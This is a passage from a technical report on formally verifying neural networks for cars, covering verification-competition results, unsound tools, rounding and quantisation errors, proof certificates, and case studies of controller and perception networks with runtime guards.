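The competition also includes VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million weights, roughly 80 to 150 times as many as the traffic-sign networks have. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 VGG-16 instances.

The input sets explain this. Some of the VGG-16 instances allow a change to one pixel, while others allow changes to all 150,528 input values. The first layer of VGG-16 applies 64 filters, each 3 by 3 pixels, at every position in the image. One changed pixel can therefore affect at most 9 × 64 = 576 of about 3.2 million ReLUs in that layer, and only those whose input can cross zero need relaxing. The effect spreads in later layers, but the tool starts with nearly all of the first layer fixed. α,β-CROWN took 9 to 26 seconds for the easier instances and 17 to 19 minutes for the last three.

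In the binarised networks, a small change has a much greater effect. If a neuron's input can lie anywhere between −0.01 and 0.01, the output of a ReLU can vary by 0.01. A binarised neuron outputs −1 for a negative input and +1 for a positive one, so its output can vary by 2.

One benchmark tests the effect of undecided ReLUs, those whose inputs can cross zero, almost in isolation. It uses a tool called ReluSplitter to add more of these ReLUs to a network without changing the function the network computes. The property and the correct answer also stay the same. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck decided all 120 instances, some of which use the original networks, while PyRAT decided 78% and SuperSimple 43%.

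Networks trained to be easy to verify can pose the same difficulty. Before the competition, Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness properties of six such image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, and it failed to decide 5% of them. For images of 32 by 32 pixels and changes of up to 2/255, the undecided share was 6.6% for the standard network and 14.3% for a wider one. When the training and the properties both used changes of up to 8/255, the undecided share was about 1.3% for either width. Width matters in some cases, but an engineer can't predict the result from it.

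Reducing the number of inputs makes verification much easier. In the cGAN benchmark, one network generates camera images of a vehicle ahead from five numbers: the distance and four values that control the surroundings. A second network then estimates the distance from the image. The property to verify is that this estimate stays close to the requested distance. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck decided 20 of the 21 instances, proving eight and refuting twelve. The tools only have to search five dimensions, regardless of how many pixels the image has. However, the proofs cover only images that the generator can produce.

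The input set can also be physically small. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the 100 instances in the MetaRoom benchmark, which concerns cameras on indoor robots, but the permitted camera movements are only around 0.01 mm or 0.00025 degrees. A car at 20 mph travels 0.01 mm in about a millionth of a second.

Memory imposes a separate limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin computed CROWN bounds for a network with 4,096 input values, as many as in a 64-by-64 grey image, and one hidden layer of 262,144 neurons. A batch of 2,048 inputs needed almost 27 GB, more than the graphics processors in the competition have. Spreading the work over two processors halved the memory needed on each. In branch and bound, however, they found that most of the memory went to the adjustable slopes that the tool stores for each neuron, so compressing the weight file would not help much.

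It is hard to say exactly how far this is from a production car. In the review cited earlier, Borg and colleagues mention large networks with hundreds of millions of weights, which is VGG-16's size or larger. The gap in image size is easier to calculate. A one-megapixel colour camera delivers three million values per frame, about 370 times as many as the competition's YOLO network receives.

### Wrong answers that nobody notices

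A wrong answer loses 150 points and 15 correct answers earn them back, so a tool that is wrong once in 16 answers still breaks even. That error rate, about 6%, would be unacceptable for a tool whose proofs replace tests in a safety case. The leading tools do far better, with one penalty for α,β-CROWN and none for Vibecheck or PyRAT.

The number of penalties can both understate and overstate the risk, because it counts invalid and missing counterexamples the same as false proofs. An invalid counterexample wastes an engineer's time, whereas a false proof may end up in the safety case. Agate received 955 penalties, and David Shriver, who wrote the tool, attributes the invalid counterexamples among them to a last-minute bug in the code that wrote them out.

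False proofs are also harder to catch. When two tools disagree, the organisers run the network on the counterexample, and if it is valid, the tool that reported a proof loses points. If no tool finds a counterexample, a false proof earns the same 10 points as a correct one. On the YOLO and VGG-16 benchmarks, no tool found a counterexample to any instance, so this check could not have exposed a false proof.

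ACT's results on the ViT benchmark deserve suspicion. The benchmark has 200 robustness instances for two small vision transformers. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of them, while ACT reported a proof for all 200, each in about a second, and received full marks. On the CIFAR-100 image benchmark, ACT proved only 35 instances and α,β-CROWN proved 127, so a fault in ACT seems more likely than a breakthrough. The competition has no way to determine which it was. The ViT benchmark's designers had removed instances for which an attack found a counterexample, and they warn that the benchmark may fail to expose unsound tools.

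SobolBox has the same weakness. It samples many inputs, searches near the most extreme outputs, and reports that a property holds if it finds no violation. Its author calls these results unsound because no finite sample can rule out a violation elsewhere. The competition still accepted 204 of them as correct, and SobolBox earned the full score on two benchmarks. Readers therefore cannot tell from the percentage of instances a tool "verified" whether it proved anything. NNV and n2v also include a sampling mode, which NNV's developers describe as giving probabilistic guarantees. Such results can be useful evidence, but a safety case should present them as statistical claims.

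The α,β-CROWN team proposed SoundnessBench, a benchmark of 60 instances, some with counterexamples that were deliberately hidden from the usual search methods. A tool that mistakes a failed search for a proof is likely to be caught. Vibecheck proved 14 instances, refuted 39 and received no penalties, while NeuralSAT received eight penalties. α,β-CROWN decided 59 instances correctly and received one penalty, its only one in the regular track.

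### From the verified network to the code in the car

Even a correct proof usually applies to a network that calculates with exact real numbers, whereas a car's computer stores a limited number of digits and rounds after each operation. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) points out that verifiers described as sound are sound only for the full-precision network, and argues that this network is the wrong target for verification.

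Because of rounding, the result of a sum can depend on the order of addition. With 32-bit floating-point numbers, adding 100,000,000 and −100,000,000 and then 1 gives 1. Adding −100,000,000 and 1 first gives −100,000,000, because the format cannot represent −99,999,999, and adding 100,000,000 then gives 0. A network adds thousands of products, in an order that depends on the software library, the compiler and the chip.

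Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give an example in which floating-point rounding makes a proven property fail. The network operation SoftSign computes x / (|x| + 1), which never decreases as x grows. In 32-bit arithmetic, however, an input of 15 gives 0.9375, while an input of about 15.000003 gives 0.93749994. A proof from the formula that a larger input never gives a smaller output would therefore not hold for the program. Drawing on earlier research, they write that such discrepancies are large enough to invalidate many of the proofs that network verifiers produce.

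The verifier's own arithmetic is a second source of error. α,β-CROWN calculates its bounds with 32-bit or 64-bit floating-point numbers, so rounding can make a bound appear just under the limit when it is actually just above it. PyRAT's developers say it accounts for rounding, but in 2026 they limited that claim to CPU calculations. The tool ran on a machine without a GPU in 2025 and on one with a GPU in 2026.

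A safety margin can cover both errors if they have a known upper bound. In the lane-keeping example, the steering error has to stay below 0.0147 radians. If the verifier's rounding error and the difference between the exact network and the car's program together never exceed 0.0001 radians, it is enough to prove a limit of 0.0146 radians for the exact network. For a classifier, the winning score would have to lead by more than twice the largest error in any score. The safety case needs separate evidence that the 0.0001 bound holds for every input in the set, which a comparison on test images cannot provide.

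The same difficulty arose in judging counterexamples. Earlier editions of the competition accepted a counterexample that met the conditions within a small tolerance, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another received credit for refuting it. Since 2026, the input has to lie exactly inside the input set, and the organisers run it through a fixed version of a reference program. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is valid and refutes any proof. If the output violates the property only with an allowance of up to 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets its 10 points, but a tool that reported a proof loses nothing.

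The tolerance rule probably explains a contradiction in the cruise control results. Of the benchmark's 50 instances, α,β-CROWN proved 34 and Vibecheck refuted 17. That adds up to 51, so the two best tools gave opposite answers on at least one instance, yet neither received a penalty. If the tolerance rule is the reason, the output is so close to the limit that the verdict depends on rounding. A carmaker should treat such a property as unproved and add a margin.

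### Quantisation and compilation

Rounding errors in 32-bit arithmetic are tiny compared with those from quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer bits, often eight. Carmakers may use it to save memory and energy. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) treats the rounding of the weights as an unknown error of limited size and proves properties for every error within the limit. Rounding to eight bits shifts a weight by up to 0.2% of the range of weights in its layer. The paper allowed shifts of that size in one layer of a handwritten-digit classifier with five hidden layers. Its method proved that the answer stayed correct for 69 of 100 images, compared with 13 for an earlier method.

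A quantised network in a car would normally have rounded weights in every layer. Tumlin and colleagues' method can cover several layers at once, but the computation grows steeply, and the method does not yet model the chip's integer arithmetic. It may be simpler to quantise first and then verify the quantised network. The proof then applies to the final weights, but must still account for how the chip rounds intermediate results.

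Compilation raises a similar problem, because a compiler may replace a convolution, the sliding-filter operation in image networks, with a mathematically equivalent calculation that rounds differently. Manino and colleagues note that ONNX, the file format used in the competition, doesn't include enough detail to determine which calculation the program will perform.

Verifying the program itself would avoid the question, and companies already use tools that do this to find bugs in large programs or prove their absence. Manino and colleagues tried eight of these tools on 912 small C programs for which the right answer was known in advance. The programs contained anything from a single mathematical function to a complete network of up to 170,000 weights. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict for 11% of the programs and an incorrect one for 3%, so roughly one verdict in five was wrong.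 The tools could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time. The researchers used the tools' settings from a 2024 competition, and they report constant but uneven progress over the years. For now, a carmaker can either get a proof about an idealised network of useful size or make an unreliable attempt at a proof about the real code of a very small one.

### Certificates and tool qualification

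Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but to accept a proof, an assessor would have to trust the tool or repeat its work. A proof certificate removes most of that burden by recording the proof's steps in a form that a much simpler program can check.

The small network from the previous section, with y = ReLU(x + 0.5) − ReLU(x − 0.5), shows what a certificate might contain. To prove y ≤ 1.05, the certificate could state that the tool split the input range at x = 0 and, on the right half, used the line with slope 1 as the lower bound of the second ReLU. The checker recalculates the two straight-line bounds on y, 0.5 on the left and 1 on the right, using exact fractions. The check doesn't depend on how the tool found the split or the slope, so a bug in the search cannot produce a false proof that passes. For a large network, the certificate may list millions of such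 pieces. The organisers of VNN-COMP regard mandatory certificates as a longer-term goal. Certificates would expose a false proof even when no other tool finds a counterexample, but a certificate for the network in exact arithmetic would not cover rounding errors in the car.

Part 8 of ISO 26262 already gives car engineers a procedure for deciding how far to trust a tool. They must consider whether a malfunction of the tool could introduce an error into the product or fail to detect one, and how likely they would be to notice. The two answers determine a tool confidence level from 1 to 3. A tool at level 1 needs no qualification. At level 3, for the most safety-critical functions, the standard favours validating the tool or developing it to a safety standard.

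A verifier whose proofs replace tests can miss an error. Without an independent check, nobody is likely to notice, which would put the verifier at level 3. A certificate checker could lower that level, but the checker would also need to be verified. Running a second verifier also helps if the two don't share code. SuperSimple uses the same bound library as α,β-CROWN, so a bug in the library could make both give wrong verdicts.

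An AI agent wrote Vibecheck's code in two months, so an assessor following this procedure has no established development process to examine. Its record of 3,108 accepted answers without a penalty is better than that of several older tools, and counts as validation. But validation applies to a particular version used in a particular way. The α,β-CROWN team keeps a separate version of its tool for reproducing the competition results and tells people to use the main version for everything else. A carmaker that follows this advice cannot simply use the competition record as evidence for the version it has installed.

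### How the benchmarks are chosen

The 94% of instances that α,β-CROWN decided is weak evidence of what share of a carmaker's properties it would decide, because the instances were not a random sample of automotive problems. Benchmarks enter the regular track if at least half of the tool teams vote for them. Proposers have reason to avoid instances that every tool solves immediately or that none can solve. For CIFAR-100, the α,β-CROWN team removed the images that plain CROWN could verify. For a benchmark of database networks, the same team and its partners at Northeastern University replaced a group of linked networks with a single larger one, because switching between the linked networks was awkward or impossible for tools to verify.

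The developers also adapt their tools to the benchmarks. In *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification*, König, Bosman and colleagues (2024) instead ran several tools as supplied on 79 image classifiers. No single tool was best throughout, since some solved instances that others missed. The study found the same pattern in the 2022 competition when it compared results on individual instances instead of total scores. A team that gets "unknown" from the winner may therefore get an answer from a lower-ranked tool.

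None of the published benchmark descriptions starts from a hazard analysis of a vehicle. The traffic-sign properties use randomly selected test images and a fixed list of brightness changes, with no stated connection to camera noise, dirt or low sun. Nobody has said how badly a sign would have to be misread to endanger anyone.

The benchmark from the aircraft supplier Collins Aerospace is closer to engineering practice. Its networks estimate how long a mechanical part will last, and some of its properties require the estimate to stay within an expected range when the sensor readings are within given ranges. Seven tools decided all 62 instances, proving 45 and refuting 17. None of the named proposers is a carmaker. A carmaker could test its own networks and properties without publishing them, because the organisers have released the evaluation platform for anyone to run on an internal server.

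## Case studies of networks that decide and control

A safety property based on a hazard is easiest to write when a network's inputs are physical quantities. An engineer can define "too close to the car in front" with one distance and two speeds, whereas nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixel values. Researchers have therefore tried verifying networks that choose a speed, an acceleration or a manoeuvre, usually assuming that other components have measured the surroundings correctly.

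### A motorway predictor from 2017

In an early study at fortiss, a research institute in Bavaria, Cheng, Diehl and colleagues verified networks that suggest how a car should move on a motorway (*Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications*, 2017). The 84 inputs describe the car's own speed, the nearest vehicle in each direction and the road. The output is a probability distribution over sideways speed and forward acceleration. The property they checked is that when a vehicle is on the left, the mean suggested speed to the left stays below a limit.

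The researchers first checked that the training data contained no examples of the dangerous manoeuvre. They then encoded each network as a mixed-integer program to find the highest leftward speed it could suggest with a vehicle on the left. The labels in the table presumably give the number of layers and neurons per layer.

| Network | Highest leftward speed (m/s) | Time on 12 processor cores |
|---|---|---|
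| 4 × 10 | 0.69 | 5 seconds |
| 4 × 20 | 0.47 | 9 minutes |
| 4 × 25 | 2.11 | 28 seconds |
| 4 × 40 | 1.96 | 11 minutes |
| 4 × 50 | 1.73 | 3.7 hours |
| 4 × 60 | Maximum not found, but proved never to exceed 3 | 3.1 hours for the proof |

In the lane-keeping example, the car has 0.668 m to spare on each side. Moving sideways at 0.47 m/s, it would reach the line in 1.4 seconds, and at 2.11 m/s in 0.3 seconds. All six networks learned from the same data, but only some met the safety requirement. Clean training data therefore did not guarantee safe behaviour, and the team needed the verifier to find out which networks were acceptable.

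The proof in the last row is correct, but its limit of 3 m/s hardly protects the neighbouring vehicle, because a car moving sideways at that speed would cross the line in about 0.2 seconds. The researchers could prove this limit because it was so loose. All the results also concern the mean of the distribution, so a planner that samples from the distribution could pick a higher speed.

Cheng and colleagues used the study to propose three changes to certification. Existing practice measures whether tests have exercised every condition in the code. A single test achieves this for a network with smooth activation functions and no branches, while a ReLU network has far too many combinations of states to cover. They therefore proposed, first, replacing coverage targets with formal analysis against safety rules. Second, they wanted engineers to trace individual neurons to recognisable features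 of the scene, much as engineers now trace lines of code to requirements, but found that existing techniques could do this only in part. Third, they proposed treating the training data as part of the specification and validating it accordingly.

### A parking network at three recorded moments

In *Robustness Verification of a Reinforcement Learning-based Agent for Automated Car Parking*, Bellotti, Berta and colleagues worked with Audi on a network that had learned to park by trial and error in a driving simulator, where it succeeds 96% of the time. The network receives 61 laser distance measurements from each of the last five frames, or 305 in all, plus some signals from the car, and sets the throttle, brake, steering and reverse gear.

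The team picked three moments with other cars close by and defined two dangerous combinations of outputs for each. Between two parked cars, for example, the network must not steer hard to either side while applying 90% throttle or more. Marabou, an open-source verifier that combines an SMT solver with linear programming, reported that none of the six combinations could occur. The paper gives no run times.

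This is much weaker evidence than it sounds, because each input set contained a single recorded input from a successful parking run. A network gives one output for one input, so the team could have got the same six answers by running the network three times. They then generated 1,000 randomly noisy versions of the laser measurements at each noise level and counted how often the network gave a dangerous output. In one case it did so in 11% of the samples. With stronger noise the network more often kept the car stationary, which would leave time to hand over to the driver. These counts are test results rather than proofs, and Bellotti and colleagues leave verification over ranges of inputs to future work.

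The limits also leave a gap between 50% and 75% throttle. With a car close behind, the team ruled out reversing with the throttle between 5% and 50%, or at 75% or more, so a network that reversed at 60% would pass both checks. The team set these values by trial in the simulator, and even a proof over a wide range of inputs would have the same gap. Before looking at any proof, an assessor should therefore ask where the limits came from and whether they leave gaps.

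### From a proof about motion to a condition on the network

An expert can derive limits from the physics instead of guessing them. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) did this in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* for a car following another in a single motorway lane. KeYmaera X is a proof assistant for systems that combine continuous motion with discrete decisions. An engineer supplies the main steps of a proof and the program checks them.

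A car at position x with speed v that brakes at a constant rate b stops at x + v²/2b. Let e stand for the network's own car, o for the car ahead and L for the length of a car. The own car can still avoid a crash by braking if:

xₑ + vₑ²/2bₑ + L < xₒ + vₒ²/2bₒ

To be safe, bₑ must be the weakest braking the controlled car can count on, and bₒ the strongest braking the other car might use. The controller may act only once every T seconds, so an action other than braking is allowed only if the inequality would still hold after T seconds of that action.

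Suppose the controlled car travels at 30 m/s and the car ahead at 20 m/s. Both brake at 5 m/s², each is 5 m long, and the controller acts at least once a second. The controlled car needs 90 m to stop and the car ahead needs 40 m, so their positions must be more than 90 − 40 + 5 = 55 m apart. If the controlled car holds its speed for a second before braking, it needs another 30 m. If it instead accelerates at 5 m/s² for that second, it covers 32.5 m and then needs 122.5 m to stop from 35 m/s.

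| Distance between the two positions | Actions allowed |
|---|---|
| More than 55 m, up to 85 m | Brake |
| More than 85 m, up to 120 m | Brake or hold speed |
| More than 120 m | Brake, hold speed or accelerate |

Every allowed action leaves the car in a state from which it can still avoid a collision by braking. The same argument applies at every later decision, so the car never hits the one ahead, however long the trip. KeYmaera X checks the two finished proofs, one for a car ahead and one for a car behind, in about 15 seconds each. They hold for all speeds, braking rates and reaction times within the stated limits.

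The table of allowed actions now defines the property that the network must satisfy. In every state where braking would still avoid a crash, the network must pick an allowed action. If a verifier proves this, the guarantee extends to the network for trips of any length. The guarantee also depends on the surrounding software applying the brakes correctly when the network outputs "brake".

Most competition tools accept only linear conditions, and this one contains squared speeds. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) had introduced NCubeV, a tool for such cases. It encloses each curve between straight pieces, passes the resulting linear problems to an existing verifier, and checks every reported counterexample against the original curve. For small cruise control networks, it took 47 to 300 seconds to prove the condition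 or list all violations. The largest network it had handled, for aircraft collision avoidance, had 270 ReLUs. The image networks in the competitions are far larger, but their proofs cover small regions around single images, whereas NCubeV covers the whole operating range.

### What the counterexamples revealed about the simulator

Prebet and colleagues took the driving task from a published challenge, which came with a written specification, a simulator called highway-env and trained networks. They found that the networks' "brake" command lowered a target speed by 5 m/s, which did not match the specification. If a car was travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s, the command would lower the target to 15 m/s and the car would still speed up. The researchers switched the simulator to direct braking and acceleration and trained a new network.

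The new network did well in the simulator, but NCubeV found 14,917 regions of inputs in which the network broke the condition. Listing them took 3.6 hours. When the team started a simulation from one point in each region, 538 ended in a crash, and braking would have prevented all of them. When the front car braked hard, crashes rose to 3,593.

The cause lay largely in the training. Cars in highway-env follow a model that researchers developed to study congestion, and they rarely brake sharply. Training therefore included almost no emergency stops, and the network did not learn to prepare for them. The simulator also always gave the network's car full braking power, while the specification allows for weaker brakes. It probably started the cars from too narrow a range of situations as well.

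The researchers then compared three ways of using the same network, running each 1,000 times with a front car that braked hard and weak brakes on the controlled car. All runs began in states where braking would still avoid a crash. The network alone crashed in 996 runs. There were no crashes with a monitor that replaced every disallowed action with braking, or with a shield that instead picked the allowed action the network rated highest. Either one raised the average reward, the simulator's score for good driving, from 5.44 to 16.47.

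For a second network, the team made emergency braking common in training and cut the network to two layers of 16 neurons. It had no crashes in 1,000 runs behind a car that brakes hard. NCubeV still found 11,059 regions with violations in 1.9 hours, and simulations started in those regions produced 8,713 crashes with the same kind of front car. A thousand runs without a crash are compatible with a crash rate of up to about 0.3%, and random starting points may rarely fall in the dangerous regions. This is a strong argument for running a verifier for a safety case, even when nobody expects a proof.

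In 40 of those simulations, and in 181 with ordinary traffic, the car crashed even under full braking, which the proof rules out. The researchers traced these crashes to the simulator, which moves the cars in steps of a tenth of a second. With finer steps, they disappeared, but almost all the crashes caused by the network remained.

Neither network passed verification, so the study proved only that a rule for choosing actions is safe. The rule covers one lane and one other car. The network also receives data on up to three more cars, and for the verification the researchers assumed that each of these was faster than the car behind it, which would not hold if there were a traffic jam ahead.

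### Following the car forward in time

Many tools instead compute where the car can go. They start from a set of positions and speeds, bound the network's possible outputs for that set, calculate all the states the car could be in a moment later, and repeat. If the resulting states, called the reachable set, include no forbidden state, the closed loop of network, vehicle and road is safe from every starting point considered, for the period the calculation covers.

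A yearly competition, ARCH-COMP, compares such tools, whereas VNN-COMP examines networks in isolation, including in its cruise control benchmark. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes four tools and 12 benchmarks, one of which covers cruise control. In that benchmark, a network with five layers of 20 neurons sets the following car's acceleration every 0.1 seconds. The following car starts at about 30 m/s. The car ahead starts 79 to 100 m away at about 32 m/s and suddenly slows down. The gap must stay above 10 m plus the distance the following car travels in 1.4 seconds, which is about 52 m in total at its initial speed. All four tools proved that it does, in 0.12 to 3.2 seconds.

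The proof covers only five seconds, and each car's initial speed varies by only 0.2 m/s. Covering all pairs of speeds up to 40 m/s in intervals of that size is feasible, since it would take 40,000 runs, or about 33 hours at three seconds each. Extending the period is much harder, and Teuber and colleagues point out that cruise control must be safe however long the trip lasts.

Each time step of the analysis starts from the over-approximation left by the step before, so errors build up over time as they do over the layers of a network. Suppose a car is up to 1 m off the centre of its lane, and at every step the network removes a tenth of the offset. After 50 steps the true offset is at most 0.005 m. Interval arithmetic treats the offset and the correction as independent and has to allow for a correction in the wrong direction, so the computed range grows by a tenth at each step and reaches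 117 m on either side of the centre after 50 steps.

Real tools track how the network's output depends on the car's state, which removes most of this error, but the rest still compounds. If each step makes the set 1% too wide, the set is 1.6 times as wide as it should be after 50 steps and 145 times as wide after 500. One benchmark, a pole balanced on a cart, involves 500 network decisions in ten seconds. Only one tool, CORA, solved it, and only after cutting the starting ranges to 40% of their width. On a spacecraft docking task, simulated runs stayed stable while CORA's reachable set grew explosively, and no tool proved the full property.

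Splitting the starting set helps but adds computing time. For a small drone with 12 state variables, CROWN-Reach divided the starting set into 1,024 pieces and needed 58 minutes. CORA took 33 seconds, with no mention of splitting, while JuliaReach succeeded only with starting ranges a hundredth as wide. The networks in the competition have at most 1,000 neurons and five hidden layers. The benchmarks were the same as in 2025, and the tools solved essentially the same ones, some of them faster.

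The way a tool models time can reverse its result. Three tools proved that a controlled pendulum meets its specification, but the fourth, immrax, refuted this. Immrax models the network as reacting continuously, while the others hold each output until the next decision, as the specification requires. An assessor therefore has to check that the timing in the model matches that of the car's computer.

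Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, address the loss of precision by treating all the time steps as one large network and enclosing the car's motion between linear bounds. Branch and bound can then split ReLUs and physical states together, and the tool keeps the connections between steps. They report significant improvements over earlier tools, but their proofs still cover only a fixed period.

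A barrier function can guarantee safety with no time limit. It assigns a number to every state, and the engineer proves that no step can take the car from the safe side of zero to the unsafe side. In 2024 Teuber and colleagues found that comparable work using barrier functions had handled networks of at most 30 neurons. By 2026 Li and colleagues listed barrier functions among the properties that α,β-CROWN can certify at scale. The engineer still has to find a suitable function, often by training a second network.

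### Proving the guard instead of the network

The monitor and the shield in the highway study are both guards, components that check the network's output while the car is driving and replace any unsafe output. A simpler plan may be to prove properties of the guard and treat the network as a black box.

Because the proof covers only the guard, the network can be any size and can be retrained without invalidating the proof. The guard's rule is also short enough for a reviewer to read and trace back to a hazard. In the safety case, the claim that the guard always blocks unsafe actions replaces the claim that the network always chooses safe ones.

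*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection using Reachability Analysis* (2022) describes a shield that corrects a network's driving commands in multi-lane traffic with moving obstacles. In 2,000 simulated scenarios, the network collided ten times without the shield and had no collisions with it. The shield needed about 0.04 seconds of computation.

A guard can also become too large for people to review. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes shields that keep a simulated car 20 m from other traffic. The shield had a size of 358 for two lanes and a fixed speed, and 232,216 for three lanes and variable speed. The larger shield took only 50 seconds to compute, but nobody could read it. The researchers converted it into a decision tree of size 555, which a patient reviewer might be able to read.

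### Where a guard stops working

A guard needs correct data about the surroundings. In the highway study, the simulator supplied exact positions and speeds. If the true distance in the earlier example is 80 m, where only braking is safe, but the sensors report 90 m, the guard will let the car hold its speed. If the measurement error never exceeds 10 m, an engineer can add 10 m to every threshold. Increasing the reaction time T can allow for a known delay. These margins do not help if the perception network misses the other car, because the guard then has no distance to check, so the hardest evidence to provide is still about perception.

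Some designs therefore check perception as well. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes a monitor that compares the objects found by several perception networks and raises an alert if they disagree. To avoid frequent needless alerts, the monitor compares only objects within a zone around the car, which is set by the car's speed, steering angle and braking distance. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) instead describes a method that estimates how wrong the perception might be and adjusts the steering accordingly. The paper measures how much driving time this adds and marks scenarios that the corrected car could not finish safely.

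A guard may also brake too often, depending on what it assumes about other vehicles. In an example from *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (2026), a car at 120 km/h approaches another travelling at a constant 50 km/h. The faster car can brake at up to 6 m/s² and must stay at least 10 m behind. It closes the gap by 31.5 m while slowing to 50 km/h, so it can wait until it is 41.5 m away to brake. If the car ahead might also brake at 6 m/s² until it stops, the distance rises to 86.5 m. The longer distance is safe in more situations, but in dense traffic other drivers will move into the gap and make the guard brake again. A guard can instead step in only when the probability of a violation exceeds a threshold, as in the parking system of *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), but the safety case must then justify the probability it relies on.

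The guard must also have a safe action available. Prebet and colleagues' proof applies only if, at the start, braking would still avoid a crash. If a car travelling at 20 m/s cuts in 40 m ahead of one at 30 m/s, the distance is already below the required 55 m, so the proof does not apply. Their rule for a car ahead is to brake, and their rule for a car behind is to accelerate away, each with a separate proof. With cars close on both sides, the two rules could require opposite actions.

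*Dual Stress* (2026) describes a monitor that raises alarms during automatic navigation. Its developers reran 85 simulated collisions with full braking from the moment of the alarm, and this prevented 82 of them. They had not yet investigated the other three, or tested how many collisions the same braking would prevent at times without an alarm. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) stresses that guards have to act early enough for sensors, computers and brakes to respond before the safety margin is gone.

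Finally, the rest of the software has to act on the guard's requests. *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a simulated encounter with animals crossing the road in which a rule-based guard requested braking. The software scored the original plan higher than the request and drove on. The car braked later, but too late to prevent collisions. Even a valid proof that the guard detects every conflict would not have prevented them.

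The shield in the highway study nearly had a similar problem, because in its usual form it checks actions only while traffic behaves as the proof assumes. The simulator departed from those assumptions so often that the shield would have been off most of the time, and Prebet and colleagues had to relax the check to get their results. An assessor should ask how often the shield is active in real traffic and what the car does when the shield is off.

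### Checking every point on a grid

Aviation researchers have tried checking a network exhaustively and storing corrections for its mistakes. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) studied two simplified systems that advise pilots how to avoid a collision. For both, a large table gives the right advice for every combination of inputs on a grid. The full table for such a system needs at least 4 GiB of memory, too much for current aircraft computers, so the researchers trained small networks to reproduce it.

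They then ran the networks on every grid point, about 2.2 million for the system that advises turns and 36.5 million for the one that advises climbs and descents. The networks gave the right advice for 99.65% of the points for turns and 97.77% of those for climbs and descents. The team put the remaining points in a lookup table, which the computer checks before it uses the network. The networks and lookup tables together take up 4.8 MiB for turns and 223 MiB for climbs and descents, and an answer takes less than a tenth of a millisecond. Even a poor network would be safe in this design, but it would need a larger lookup table.

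The guarantee holds only at the grid points. In flight, the computer rounds the measured values to the nearest point, and the exhaustive check does not show that the advice for that point is also right for the actual values. According to Christensen and colleagues, an earlier safety net closed this gap with formal verification. Its builders divided part of the input space into 304,000 boxes, used verifiers to check that the network agreed with the table throughout each box, and stored the boxes that failed.

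Automotive functions rarely have a complete table of correct outputs, but the highway rule could provide one for cruise control. Distances up to 200 m and two speeds up to 40 m/s, in steps of 0.5 m and 0.5 m/s, give about 2.6 million combinations, which a computer can check quickly. The method does not extend to Cheng and colleagues' motorway predictor, whose 84 inputs would give about 2 × 10²⁵ combinations even with only two values each.

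## Case studies of networks that read camera images

Requirements for networks that read camera images are hard to specify formally, because nobody can write "contains a pedestrian" as a condition on pixel values. Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025) make the same point in *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* about lane markings, which nobody can realistically define by the colours of their pixels. A precise requirement is easy to write for a lane detector's output, for example that its estimate of the distance to the lane centre must stay close to the true distance. But the true distance is a fact about the road, and a verifier that works only with the network's weights and a set of pixel values cannot obtain it.

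*Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) proposes partial requirements taken from the driving task, for example that objects do not vanish between frames, or that certain changes in lighting make no difference. The first requirement concerns a sequence of images. At the time, verifiers for image networks did not handle sequences, and verifiers for control systems could rarely handle inputs as large as images.

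Most proofs therefore cover small pixel changes around single images, as in the traffic-sign and YOLO benchmarks. Enlarging the region of allowed changes to include night does not work, however much computing power is available. Suppose the asphalt has a brightness of 0.4 and the lane marking 0.8 by day, on a scale from 0 to 1, and that these fall to 0.1 and 0.3 at night. The marking changes by 0.5, so the region must allow every pixel to change by up to 0.5, independently of its neighbours.

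The region then includes the night image. It also includes an image in which the marking is as dark as the asphalt, and another in which a bright new marking runs diagonally across the lane. A good steering network should react to both, so it violates the property that the steering hardly changes anywhere in the region. Nearly all the remaining images look like television static, which, as Ghalan and colleagues point out, no camera could produce.

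### Steering between clear weather and fog

Ghalan and colleagues chose a much narrower input set for their steering networks. The CARLA driving simulator can render a scene twice from exactly the same camera position, once in clear conditions and once in fog, at night or in low sun. The input set consists of all blends of the two renders:

x(s) = x_clear + s(x_degraded − x_clear), for s in [0, 1]

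The image is clear at s = 0, has full-strength fog at s = 1, and is a blend of the two in between. One of the highway networks takes images of 84 by 28 pixels in three colours, or 7,056 values. A pixel region would let each value vary separately, whereas in the blend they all depend on the single number s.

The researchers trained two networks for each of two simulated roads, a highway and an urban arterial with tighter corners. They trained one network of each pair only on clear images and the other on images from all four conditions. Each network has three convolutional and two fully connected layers. The researchers trained each to imitate a larger network because they assumed that a verifiable network must be small. Yet the largest of the four has 101,888 ReLUs, almost as many as the roughly 107,000 in the network it imitates. Depth seems to matter as well as size, because deeper networks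 with the same number of neurons had bounds 2.3 to 3.7 times as wide.

The safety limit comes from the lane-keeping example at the start of the report, where the car has 0.668 m to spare on either side and a sustained steering error of 0.84 degrees uses up that margin. The networks express steering as a fraction of 70 degrees, so the tolerance on their output is 0.0120.

To check one network in one condition, the researchers take a pair of images at every eighth steering decision, or about every 14 m, which gives 133 positions on the arterial. At each position they divide the range of s into 16 pieces. For each piece, CROWN bounds how far the network's steering can move from its steering on the clear image. The researchers average the worst bound at each position over the whole lap, and the averages to the left and to the right must both stay within the tolerance. With only four pieces per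 position, the bound in one case was 1.07 times the tolerance.

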